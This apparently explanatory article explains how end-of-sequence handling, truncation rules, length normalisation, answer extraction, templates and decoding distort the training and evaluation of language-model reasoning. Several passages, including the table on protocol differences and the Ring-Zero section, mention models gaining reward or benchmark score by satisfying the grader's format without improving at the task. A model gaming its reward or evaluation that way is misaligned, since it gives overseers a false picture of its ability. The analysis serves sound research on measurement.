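Generation can also continue after a model has ended its output correctly. The generation program stops only at the end tokens on its list, and that list can be incomplete. Many chat models use two end tokens, one for the end of a document and one for the end of a conversational turn.

*IBBench-Light* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how an incomplete list affects a score. The benchmark checks whether a model handles an instruction inside a document as the user wants. Each document, such as an email, contains a reference code and a short instruction, for example to reply with a certain codeword. The 288 prompts form 144 pairs, in which one prompt asks the model to carry out the instruction and the other asks only for the reference code. A pair counts as a success if both replies match the expected text exactly, apart from small differences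 such as capital letters.

The researchers ran Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, twice on all the prompts, with the same weights, greedy decoding and a limit of 32 tokens per output. In the first run, the program recognised only the end token listed in the settings of the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. In the second, it recognised all the end tokens in the model's configuration, which also include the one that closes Phi's turn in a conversation.

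| | Tokenizer's end token only | Full set of end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction carried out correctly | 0 of 144 | 118 of 144 |
| Reference code reported correctly | 0 of 144 | 82 of 144 |
| Both correct | 0 of 144 | 62 of 144 |
| Outputs that hit the length limit | 272 of 288 | 0 of 288 |

In the first run, all 288 outputs continued after the token that closes the turn. Sixteen later reached the end token that the program recognised, but only after adding extra text. This comparison is even simpler than the one at Baidu because it involved no training. With identical weights and greedy decoding, both runs should produce the same tokens until the model first closes its turn, so the difference in score comes from what the first run added afterwards.

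Even with the full set of end tokens, the model still failed on 82 pairs. The earlier score of zero had hidden both these real failures and the successes, because every reply looked wrong.

Zhou and colleagues had also tested four models earlier, using the tokenizer's end token to stop each one. Phi came last with 2 successful pairs, and the best model had 97. How much of Phi's low score came from the stopping rule is unknown, because that run also used compressed weights and different hardware. They didn't record where the outputs stopped, and the saved text isn't enough to determine the rule's effect.

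An incomplete list is easy to create. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a documentation page on how Hugging Face's library loads models, explains that saving a model writes separate settings files for the model, generation and the tokenizer. Current software reads the end token from the generation file, while older software read it from the model file. If someone edits only one of the files, their settings can conflict without any error message.

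The same mismatch can arise in training. Some base models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, come with a conversation template that ends each turn with a different token from the model's default end token. Hugging Face tells users to set the end token to match the template, because otherwise the model's replies may not end correctly.

A wrong list of end tokens is quick to correct, and the existing weights can then be retested. The researchers at Baidu had to repeat the training. Tsilivis and colleagues don't explain why some of their multiplication models didn't stop. A masked end token or a wrong setting would probably have affected all their checkpoints, but most of those learned to stop, so too little training is the most likely cause. The affected models still didn't stop after reinforcement learning.

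## Why does paying for correct answers not teach a model to stop?

A model that doesn't reliably stop when reinforcement learning begins could in principle learn to do so during training, because the updates also change the probability of the end-of-sequence token. The affected multiplication models didn't, probably because they earned the same reward whether or not they stopped after the answer. This explanation is derived from the standard formula for the updates. Tsilivis and colleagues don't offer it and didn't test it on their models.

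### The average update after the answer is zero

Suppose the verifier reads an output only up to the end of the answer. Then nothing the model writes after the last digit can change the reward. The other rollouts in the group don't depend on this one, so its advantage $A$ is fixed once that digit is written.

The model now samples another token $v$, which has probability $p(v)$. The update moves the weights in the direction $A\,\nabla \ln p(v)$, where $\nabla$ stands for the derivative with respect to the weights. The average update at this position weights each possible token by its probability:

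$$\sum_v p(v)\,A\,\nabla \ln p(v) = A \sum_v \nabla p(v) = A\,\nabla \sum_v p(v) = A\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses the rule $p\,\nabla \ln p = \nabla p$. The last step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one, so raising some of them must lower others by the same total. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity to show that a training program can subtract an average reward without biasing the updates. The identity applies to any quantity fixed before the model samples the token, including a reward the model has already earned.

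The updates to the end token's score cancel on average. Let $q$ be the token's probability at some position after the answer. If the model samples it, the update raises its score in proportion to $A(1-q)$. If the model samples anything else, the update lowers its score in proportion to $Aq$. Suppose $q = 0.001$ and $A = 1.73$, the advantage from the earlier group of four with one accepted rollout. In a thousand samples, the model picks the end token about once, for an update proportional to $+1.728$, and the other 999 updates are each proportional to about $-0.0017$, so the total is about zero. In a short run, the model may sample the end token too rarely for the updates to balance, so the token's probability can drift.

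Reinforcement learning can only reinforce an ending that the model has sampled, whereas next-token prediction can teach it one it has never produced.

The same reward does discourage a model from stopping too early. An output that stops before the answer scores 0, and if other rollouts in the group succeed, the update makes the end token less likely at that point. But the reward does not train the model to stop once it has given the answer.

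### What can move the end token anyway

The average is zero only if the tokens after the answer don't affect how heavily the update counts. GRPO breaks this condition when it divides each token's contribution by the length of the output, because stopping makes the output shorter. Suppose an output has length $n$ if the model stops right after the answer and length $m$ if it continues. The average push on the end token's score is then proportional to

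$$A\,q(1-q)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Since $m$ is larger than $n$, the bracket is positive, so the push is towards stopping after a correct answer, where $A$ is positive, and towards continuing after a wrong one. This is a special case of a bias Liu and colleagues describe, in which dividing by length favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones.

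This gives the multiplication models little help, even though the formula that Tsilivis and colleagues print includes the division. The push toward stopping contains the factor $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the model stops. The factor is 0.25 for a model that stops half the time and about 0.001 for one with $q = 0.001$, so the push is about 250 times weaker for the model that needs it more.

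The wrong outputs may even have affected stopping more than the correct ones did. At the start of reinforcement learning, a correct output usually took the long format of 59 tokens and a wrong guess the short format of 13. If either could run on for another 200 tokens, the bracket would be about 0.013 for the correct output and 0.072 for the wrong one. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the model uses the same mechanism to stop in both formats, the net effect is to discourage stopping. This is speculative, because the length limit is unknown and the model may handle the two formats differently.

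Liu and colleagues tested the bias on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for any output containing the correct final answer. Under GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. They then removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. It prevented the runaway growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. They also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's own formula doesn't have it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pre-training, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

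Other researchers have found that dividing by length keeps outputs from growing. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 104 billion weights with and without the division. Its outputs stayed the same length throughout training with the division and grew considerably without it. The division pushes the lengths of correct and wrong outputs in opposite directions, so its net effect depends on the mix of the two, which could explain why the findings disagree. But the experiments also differed in model, data and algorithm, so they don't establish which mix produces which result.

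The end token's probability can also change because the same weights compute the probabilities at every position and for every prompt. An update that makes a correct calculation more likely can therefore change what follows the answer. The identity above does not determine the direction of this side effect. Tang and colleagues found that the model's outputs kept getting longer on simple questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. The model had little left to learn from the accuracy reward on such questions, so the growth probably came from updates on other prompts.

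All of these influences disappear when every rollout in every group is correct. The advantages are then zero, so the weights stop changing unless there is a drift penalty, which the multiplication runs didn't have. A model that has learned to multiply perfectly but not to stop would stay that way however long training continued. All-correct groups become more common as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows this for competition mathematics.

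Some methods create a signal in such groups. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) proposes cutting off any output that is unusually long for its group and recomputing its reward. This wouldn't help a multiplication model that always keeps writing after the answer. If all the outputs reach the length limit, none is unusually long. Even if one were cut after the answer, it would still earn the full reward.

### Correct answers followed by repetition

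Larger models also run on after a correct answer. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to two base models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Both trained on the same mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, no drift penalty and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen's correct outputs grew steadily as its reasoning got longer, while the average length of Llama's correct outputs rose sharply to the limit. The researchers read Llama's outputs and found that it typically began with a boxed answer and then repeated itself until the program cut it off.

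These outputs counted as correct, so the evaluation must have accepted a boxed answer followed by repetition. The model had the same fault as the multiplication models, but the fault didn't cause its answers to be scored incorrectly. Llama's scores rose only slightly, and they fell on one school mathematics benchmark. This poor result was probably real, since text that a model writes after its answer can't improve that answer.

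Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, since both models received the same reinforcement learning. They then trained Llama on another 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before reinforcement learning. With one collection of pages, the model still produced a box followed by endless repetitions of the word "Solution". Two other collections gave much better results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes similar behaviour on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Llama models usually guessed one expression and padded it with repeated answers or gibberish. When the researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B briefly on correctly formatted examples, reinforcement learning went much as it had in their main experiments.

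Llama and Qwen diverged under the same reward, which fits the derivation but doesn't prove it. If the reward doesn't depend on what follows the answer, a model's behaviour after the answer should depend mostly on what it learned before reinforcement learning and on side effects of the updates, so two models could diverge.

### How a small stopping probability lowers the score

A model that rarely stops can still get some of its answers accepted, because it has another chance to stop at every step. If the end token has the same probability $q$ at each step and there are $L$ tokens left before the limit, the chance that the model stops in time is

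$$s = 1 - (1-q)^L.$$

Here $(1-q)^L$ is the chance of sampling some other token $L$ times in a row. For $q = 0.001$ and $L = 200$, $s$ is about 0.18. If 95% of the model's answers are correct and the evaluation rejects every output that doesn't end, the recorded accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.18$, or about 17%.

The result also depends on whether the evaluation allows extra text between the answer and the end token. If it doesn't, a correct answer counts only if the model stops immediately after it, and the recorded accuracy is $0.95 \times q$. The table shows both cases for a model that is correct 95% of the time and has 200 tokens left.

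| Probability of the end token at each step | Chance of stopping before the limit | Recorded accuracy if extra text is allowed | Recorded accuracy if the model must stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 63% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 93% | 2% |

All four models are equally good at the task. Yet under the tolerant rule, raising $q$ from 0.001 to 0.02 would lift recorded accuracy from 17% to 93%, which would look like a huge improvement in multiplication. Recorded accuracy also depends on the length limit. With $q = 0.001$, doubling the remaining space to 400 tokens raises it from 17% to 31% without any change to the model.

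The formula applies to sampling. Under greedy decoding, which Tsilivis and colleagues used, a model whose end token stays at 2% never stops as long as some other token is always more likely. The same checkpoint could therefore score 93% with sampling and 0% with greedy decoding. Real models also don't keep $q$ constant. A model stuck in a loop may assign the end token less and less probability, and then the formula overstates its chance of stopping.

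### A reward that requires an ending

The obvious alternative is to make the reward depend on the ending. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues compared a training reward that did this with one that didn't. To save computing power, they ran the comparison on a model with 104 billion weights instead of their main model, which had a trillion. They started reinforcement learning from a base model without first training it on example solutions, so it had no special practice at ending an answer.

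The reward was the sum of two parts, each 0 or 1. One checked whether the final answer was correct and the other whether the output had the required structure. The researchers tried two versions of the structure:

| | Loose format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | between an opening and a closing tag | between an opening and a closing tag |
| Answer | anywhere after the reasoning | between its own opening and closing tags |
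| Ending | no requirement | end token after the final closing tag |

Under the loose format, outputs quickly got longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the raw outputs and found that the model kept adding garbled text after its answer. This didn't happen under the strict format, which they used for all further training. They show the result in a plot but give no numbers in the text.

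They write that under the strict format, only outputs that ended properly received any credit. The reward formula doesn't quite imply this. If its two parts were independent, a correct answer without an ending would lose the structure point but keep the accuracy point. So the accuracy check must also have depended on the structure, perhaps because it looked for the answer between the closed tags.

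Tang and colleagues call the garbled text an exploitation of the loose format, but the model may not have gained anything from it. If nothing after the answer affects the reward, the updates don't discourage useless text there. The comparison also changed two things, the tags around the answer and the required end token. The closed tag alone might have helped by clearly signalling to the model that the answer is over. So the experiment shows that the strict format as a whole worked, but not that the end token was decisive.

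The run with the loose format differs from the multiplication runs, where the reward credited correct answers even when the model kept writing after them. In *Ring-Zero*, the training reward stopped rising, and the paper gives no sign that the model was still getting better at mathematics. The paper doesn't explain why the reward stagnated. Without a tag to close the answer, the verifier may have treated some of the garbled text as part of it and rejected correct answers. In that case, the run would be an example of blocked learning. The model may also have failed to improve for some other reason.

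A reward that requires the response to end can only work if some rollouts already end properly. A model that never samples the end token would get a reward of 0 on every rollout and learn nothing.

### What training programs do with truncated rollouts

Even if the reward has no term for how a rollout ends, the training program has to handle rollouts that reach the length limit. Such a rollout may be a sound argument that needed more room, a correct answer followed by rubbish, or one sentence repeated a hundred times. Without further checks, the program can detect only that the end token is missing.

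Many programs give every truncated rollout the score of a wrong answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes this as a reward of 1 if the output is correct and no longer than a chosen limit, and 0 otherwise. This reward can quickly teach a model to be brief if most of its outputs already fit. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the outputs were cut off at the start of training, and the verifier couldn't reliably reward those that had not reached an answer. The share of truncated outputs soon fell and stayed low.

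A model that rarely stops has more difficulty learning to stop. Suppose it is correct 95% of the time, its chance $q$ of stopping at each token is 0.001, and 200 tokens remain. Then 17% of its rollouts are both correct and complete, and about 53% of groups of four contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, which is plenty to learn from. With $q = 0.0001$, only 7% of groups contain both, and with $q = 0$ there is no signal, even for the multiplication that the model gets right.

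According to *DAPO*, the main objection to this treatment is that it punishes sound reasoning for being long. The paper tested two alternatives while training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. The first, overlong filtering, leaves truncated rollouts out of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this filter as a factor that multiplies each rollout's contribution and is 1 if the output contains the end token and 0 if it doesn't. The second, soft overlong punishment, subtracts a penalty that grows with length. In *DAPO* the penalty started at 16,384 tokens and rose linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so an output of 18,432 tokens lost half a point.

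The researchers added their techniques one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts. Filtering raised the score from 30 to 36. Another change brought it to 38, and the soft penalty then raised it to 41. Each gain depends on which techniques were already in place, so these figures don't show that filtering is twice as good as the penalty.

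A model that never stops can still learn the task under the penalty. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If every output reaches the limit and the verifier still checks the answers, the penalty lowers these rewards to 0 and −2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the shared penalty cancels and correct outputs keep their advantage over wrong ones. As soon as one correct output ends earlier, it scores higher than the others.

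If training filters out rollouts that reach the limit and every rollout reaches it, the model learns nothing. With this filtering, the affected multiplication models could not have improved through rollouts that ran on.

When only some rollouts end, the effect of filtering depends on whether the program removes the truncated rollouts before or after it computes the advantages. If it removes them first and the model is nearly always correct, the remaining rewards are nearly all 1, so the advantages are nearly all zero and nothing encourages the model to end more often. If it computes the advantages with the truncated rollouts scored as 0 and then removes them, the correct outputs that ended have positive advantages, and the update makes their endings more likely.

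*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares masks that, judging by their names, differ in exactly this way. With the mask applied before the advantages were computed, the share of truncated outputs rose. Accuracy kept rising among the outputs that finished but fell across all outputs, so measuring only the finished ones would have hidden the decline. The final training recipe used no mask.

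| Treatment of truncated rollouts | If no rollout ends | If a few rollouts end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward any correct answer before the cut | The model learns the task but has no reason to stop | The same |
| Score as wrong | No update | The model learns the task and learns to stop |
| Subtract a gradual penalty | The model learns the task | It also learns to stop earlier |
| Remove, then compute advantages | No update | Little reason to stop if most answers are correct |
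| Compute advantages with a score of 0, then remove | No update | The model learns to stop after correct answers |

The entries follow from the formulas and leave out the side effects of shared weights and division by length, so measured results are less clear-cut. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on a reasoning model that can use tools, found that filtering brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong outputs. Many of these were repetitive, and the researchers got better results by keeping the overlong outputs and giving them a negative reward, which taught the model to repeat itself less. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on programming models, found that masking more truncated outputs made output length grow faster towards the limit, and that masking all of them led to a rapid decline. A selective mask worked best. It spared only some truncated outputs from the penalty,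 and never those whose last 128 tokens repeated the 128 before them.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, seems to contradict this. It concludes that filtering helps a model learn when to stop. In its experiments on models that had already learned to follow instructions, a growing share of the overlong outputs were repetitive and did not end when training went unfiltered. With filtering, this share fell and stayed low. But the paper measured the share of overlong outputs that were repetitive, while *rStar2-Agent* measured the share of all outputs that were overlong, so filtering could lower the first share and raise the second.

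The length limit may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the same comparison, filtering helped considerably with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and very little with about 20,000. At the lower limit, many of the truncated outputs were reasonable arguments that needed more tokens, so it makes sense not to penalize them. At the higher limit, more of them were loops, and removing a loop from the update also removes the penalty for it.

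Filtering can also stall a healthy run. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes switching on `mask_truncated_completions`, a setting that many guides recommend, which discards rollouts that hit the length limit. Many of the rollouts were long for good reasons, so the program discarded most of each batch. Too few remained in each group to differ from one another, and the reward went flat. The training loss didn't reveal the cause. Verma recommends raising the limit in this situation and filtering only where truncation is unusual. The step from 17% to 31% in the earlier example suggests that a higher limit does little for a model that has finished its answer and can't stop.

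Truncated outputs can still be useful for training. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) puts several problems into one prompt, has the model solve them in order under a shared limit, and rewards the share it gets right. Rollouts can then earn different rewards even if all are cut off, because some get further than others. The method cut tokens per training step by 82% for a model with 4 billion weights and 79% for one with 8 billion. A filter that discarded every output without an end token would have thrown away the rewards for the problems already solved.

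## Which other differences between training and evaluation hide or invent progress?

An evaluation can mismeasure a model for reasons other than a missing ending. The evaluation code may look for the answer in the wrong place, compare it too literally with the reference, or cut the output short. It may also pick tokens differently from the training program, or present the question in a format the model wasn't trained on. Any of these differences can hide progress. They can also invent it, because a model can learn to satisfy the evaluation protocol and score higher without getting better at the task.

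| Part of the protocol | How it can hide progress | How it can invent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | The code misses a correct answer or reads another number | The model learns to put its answer where the code looks |
| Comparison with the reference | The code rejects an equal value in another form | The model learns to write answers in the reference's form |
| Length limit | The program cuts the output before the answer | The model learns to fit its output within the limit |
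| Decoding | Greedy decoding can hide a skill that the model uses only some of the time | A small shift in probabilities makes greedy accuracy jump |
| Prompt template | An unfamiliar template keeps the model from answering properly | The model gets used to the template |

### Reading the wrong number

Verma describes an evaluation that made a trained model look broken. The model came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which has a thinking mode that writes out long reasoning before the answer. The evaluation used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and allowed 512 tokens per output. The model used all of them on reasoning before it reached the box for its final answer. When the code found no box, it fell back on a search pattern that matched an intermediate number in the reasoning, and it graded that number as the answer.

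For the second evaluation, Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, switched thinking off and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the base model on the same script. The gap is two answers out of 200, and each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the training had no measurable effect.

The faulty measurement hid the model's ability, not any progress. Without the base model's score, the rise from a very low score to 90.5% after the correction could have been mistaken for a large gain from training. Verma doesn't give the first score and changed three settings at once, so it is unclear how much the limit and the fallback each lowered it. The model was trained by on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on a weaker model's outputs, but the evaluation would have been just as wrong for a model trained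 by reinforcement learning.

A fallback pattern finds a number in almost every output, but it can pick the wrong one. A common version takes the last number, so it would read "The total is 42 dollars, or 6 dollars for each of the 7 friends" as 7. Verma's replacement returns an answer only if the output contains exactly one box, and otherwise returns nothing. This separates missing answers from wrong ones, but it also treats an output that gives the same correct answer in two boxes as having no answer. The Llama model that boxed its answer and then repeated itself could have failed this test even when its answers were correct.

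How strictly a grader enforces the answer format can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A answers 50% of problems correctly and always puts its final answer in the required box. Model B answers 60% correctly but omits the box in 30% of its outputs, whether or not the answer is right. A strict grader gives A 50% and B 42%. A grader that accepts the answer anywhere in the output gives them 50% and 60%. If A and B came from the same base model and differed only in their training reward, the choice of grader would determine which reward seemed to work better.

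### Too little room for the answer

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the length limit for three reasoning models. Lowering it reduced accuracy, by an amount that depended on the model and the benchmark. The published evaluations they reviewed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, so two papers could report different scores for the same model only because their limits differed.

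Some outputs that a lower token limit cuts off would have been wrong even under a higher one. In their tests, outputs close to the limit of 32,768 tokens were almost always wrong, and even among finished outputs, longer ones were wrong more often.

A token limit that is too low in training does more harm, because it can prevent learning. Verma's first run on the number puzzle Countdown allowed 256 tokens and truncated every rollout. The final version allowed 1,024 tokens, about 3% of rollouts hit the limit, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The model could learn the task, so the first run's training setup was at fault. An evaluation with a high token limit could have correctly shown that the first run taught the model nothing.

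### Equal answers in different forms

Verma compares answers with Math-Verify, a program that treats 1/2 and 0.5, or 12 and 12.0, as equal. Developers don't always apply the same rule in training and evaluation. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer in training but evaluated with Math-Verify.

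In the multiplication runs, the evaluation was stricter than the reward. Here it was more lenient, so it could not reject a correct answer merely because of its form. The reward could reject such an answer, so part of any rise in the reward curve could come from the model learning to write answers the way the references do.

The model could evidently still learn from the strict reward. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight version with an answer checker similar to Math-Verify. The model scored 83.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 64.6% for the base model. It also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model, which Alibaba had trained to follow requests, on five of six benchmarks. (Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it won on all six, but in their results it scored 31.6% on Minerva, a set of university science problems, against 34.9% for Qwen's.) It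 is unknown whether a reward based on value would have taught the model more.

Two general-purpose evaluation programs can also give the same model different scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through LightEval and Evalchemy with the same hardware, decoding settings and random seeds. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one model scored 26.6% in both programs. The other scored 22.2% in LightEval and 17.7% in Evalchemy, or 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90. Such programs can differ in their prompts, generation software and answer extraction, and the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

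### A skill that appears only under sampling

The parity models that wrote out the steps a quarter of the time scored 62.5% under sampling but only about 50% under greedy decoding. For any share $p_{\text{cot}}$ of long examples, Tsilivis and colleagues found a sampled accuracy of

$$p_{\text{cot}} + \frac{1 - p_{\text{cot}}}{2} = \frac{1 + p_{\text{cot}}}{2}.$$

Greedy decoding never shows the steps at $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.25$ because of how the examples are formatted. A long example gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, so its first token copies the first bit of the input. A short example gives the final parity and ends. The model can't compute that parity in one step, so it assigns equal probability to the two possible short answers.

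The first token therefore equals the first bit in all of the long outputs (25% of the total) and in half of the short ones (37.5% of the total). That adds up to 62.5%, so greedy decoding picks the first bit. Of the outputs that begin this way, $37.5 / 62.5 = 60\%$ are short and end there, while 40% are long and continue with the second step. Greedy decoding therefore ends the output, and the answer is the first bit, which matches the parity half the time.

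Greedy decoding continues only if the long outputs outnumber the short ones at this point, which means

$$p_{\text{cot}} > \frac{1 - p_{\text{cot}}}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad p_{\text{cot}} > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in their experiments and proved it for a simpler model. The threshold is lower than in the multiplication task, where the first token already separates the two formats.

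| Share of long examples, $p_{\text{cot}}$ | Accuracy under sampling | Accuracy under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 100% |

Greedy decoding hides the model's skill when $p_{\text{cot}}$ is below the threshold and its remaining guesses when $p_{\text{cot}}$ is above it. It can also make learning look more sudden than it is. STaR, one of the algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tested, trains a model only on its own correct outputs. At $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.25$, 62.5% of all outputs are correct, including the 25% that are long. Long outputs therefore make up 40% of the training data (25/62.5), and a model that learned this mix exactly would write out the steps 40% of the time after one round. Sampled accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 70%, while greedy accuracy would jump from 50% to 100%.

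This calculation is idealised, but greedy accuracy in the real runs rose from chance to 100% after training on a handful of sequences. The model, the reward and both measurements worked as intended. It would be wrong to take 50% greedy accuracy as proof that the model had learned nothing, or to conclude from the jump that it learned to compute parity during reinforcement learning.

### A gain that reversed when the model could think

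In another of Verma's cases, reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B appeared to help or hurt depending on the generation mode. Under plain greedy decoding, training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 26.7% (3 problems to 8), which Verma recorded as a success. With thinking mode on, as the model is meant to be used, accuracy fell from 45.8% before training to 22.2% after, averaged over several random seeds.

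The first measurement wrongly suggested a general improvement. Verma attributes the apparent gain mainly to how the evaluation extracted an answer from a single short attempt, not to better reasoning. Training did make the model worse in thinking mode, the mode that matters most.

Smaller changes in decoding also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models and found that changing the temperature could move accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens from sampling, could move it by up to 8. Even with all settings fixed, a new random seed could change a score on AIME 2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, by up to 15 points. Running the same evaluation on different computers changed it by up to 8.

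Liu and colleagues reported that Oat-Zero-7B, the model they trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems in one greedy run. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten sampled runs and got 28.0%. The two evaluations also differed in other ways, such as their length limits, so luck may explain only part of the gap. But a single run on 30 problems has a standard error of 8 or 9 points at these scores, so it is weak evidence for any smaller gain.

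### The same weights with different prompts

A prompt template is the fixed text that a program puts around each question, such as an instruction to reason step by step and markers that show whose turn it is. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math base models with several templates before any reinforcement learning. The R1 template, named after DeepSeek-R1, describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.0% over five mathematics benchmarks with the R1 template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template, and 38.2% with no template.

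Other researchers have also published starting scores for these models. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a Qwen template, and Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
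|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, four worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 51.7% | 64.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, question only | 61.8% | 69.0% |

Each column shows results for a single model, so all the variation within it comes from the measurement. A developer who trained the larger model with the R1 template until it reached 69% could report a gain of 69 points, although the untrained model already scores 69% when it receives only the question. According to Liu and colleagues, a mismatched template can destroy a model's ability to reason, and reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

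They suspect that Qwen's developers included questions followed directly by answers in the pre-training text, which would make a bare question the prompt most like that text. A bare question isn't the fairest prompt for every model, though. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their usual template.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base models' scores, and concluded that papers probably underestimate the models' accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning. Learning to handle the template doesn't make a model better at mathematics, but it is a real improvement for someone who wants to use the model with that template.

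### How much of a gain is format?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, repeated many times, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score. It seems implausible that a model could learn that much mathematics from one problem, especially one the base model could usually solve.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that the model learned to give answers the verifier could read. In one output, the base model was asked to find the roots of an equation, but it repeated the question and then wrote "Highlight" over and over without giving an answer. To measure how much of the gain came from fixing such outputs, the researchers trained the model with a reward of 1 for any output from which the verifier could read an answer, right or wrong. The table compares this format reward with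 the usual reward for correct answers, both on the 1,209 problems.

| | Base model | Format reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% |
| Outputs with a boxed answer | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| Accuracy divided by share of boxed outputs | 60% | 69% | 74% |

The format reward alone produced 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained. This part of the gain can't come from learning which answers are correct, because the format reward contains no information about correctness. Wang and colleagues count the remaining 8.6 points, or 43 problems, as improvement beyond format.

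The last row is a rough estimate of the share of boxed answers that were correct, assuming that only boxed answers could count as right. For the base model, this share was 60%, so learning to box every answer with the same accuracy would have raised its score from 36% to 60%. The share rose even under the format reward, so that reward must have changed more than whether the model boxed its answers. It may have reduced other faults, such as outputs that went off track before the calculation was complete.

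Wang and colleagues also trained the model for 20 steps with no reward, using only a term that made its outputs more random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 63.4%. They suspect that this, too, mostly fixed the format, but leave a proper test to future work. With more of this training, the outputs became random and accuracy fell to zero.

The reward for correct answers worked as intended in these runs, and the model got better at producing answers that the evaluation could parse. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 37.6-point gain to better reasoning. The template comparison shows that the starting score of 36.0% was also low for this model.

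### Random rewards and weak baselines

A model's accuracy can rise even when its training rewards have nothing to do with its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The same random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

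Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that many such gains are smaller than they look. They examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on one training example. Most of these papers reported a starting score well below the one in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's score under a better protocol, so better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have raised the score as much as the training did.

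Changes to the prompt show how large this effect can be. Liu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 18.4 points without any training by removing Qwen's template, a gain almost as large as the one from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the criticised Spurious Rewards team, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised this model's accuracy by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt.

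But Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better protocol. Suppose a paper reports a rise from 50% to 70%, and a better protocol gives the starting model 64%. If the trained model still scores 70%, the real gain is 6 points. If its score also rises by 14 points, the gain is still 20 points. Measuring the real gain requires evaluating both models in the same way, which is hard when the trained weights are not public. The evidence for the gains was therefore weak, but the gains may still be real.

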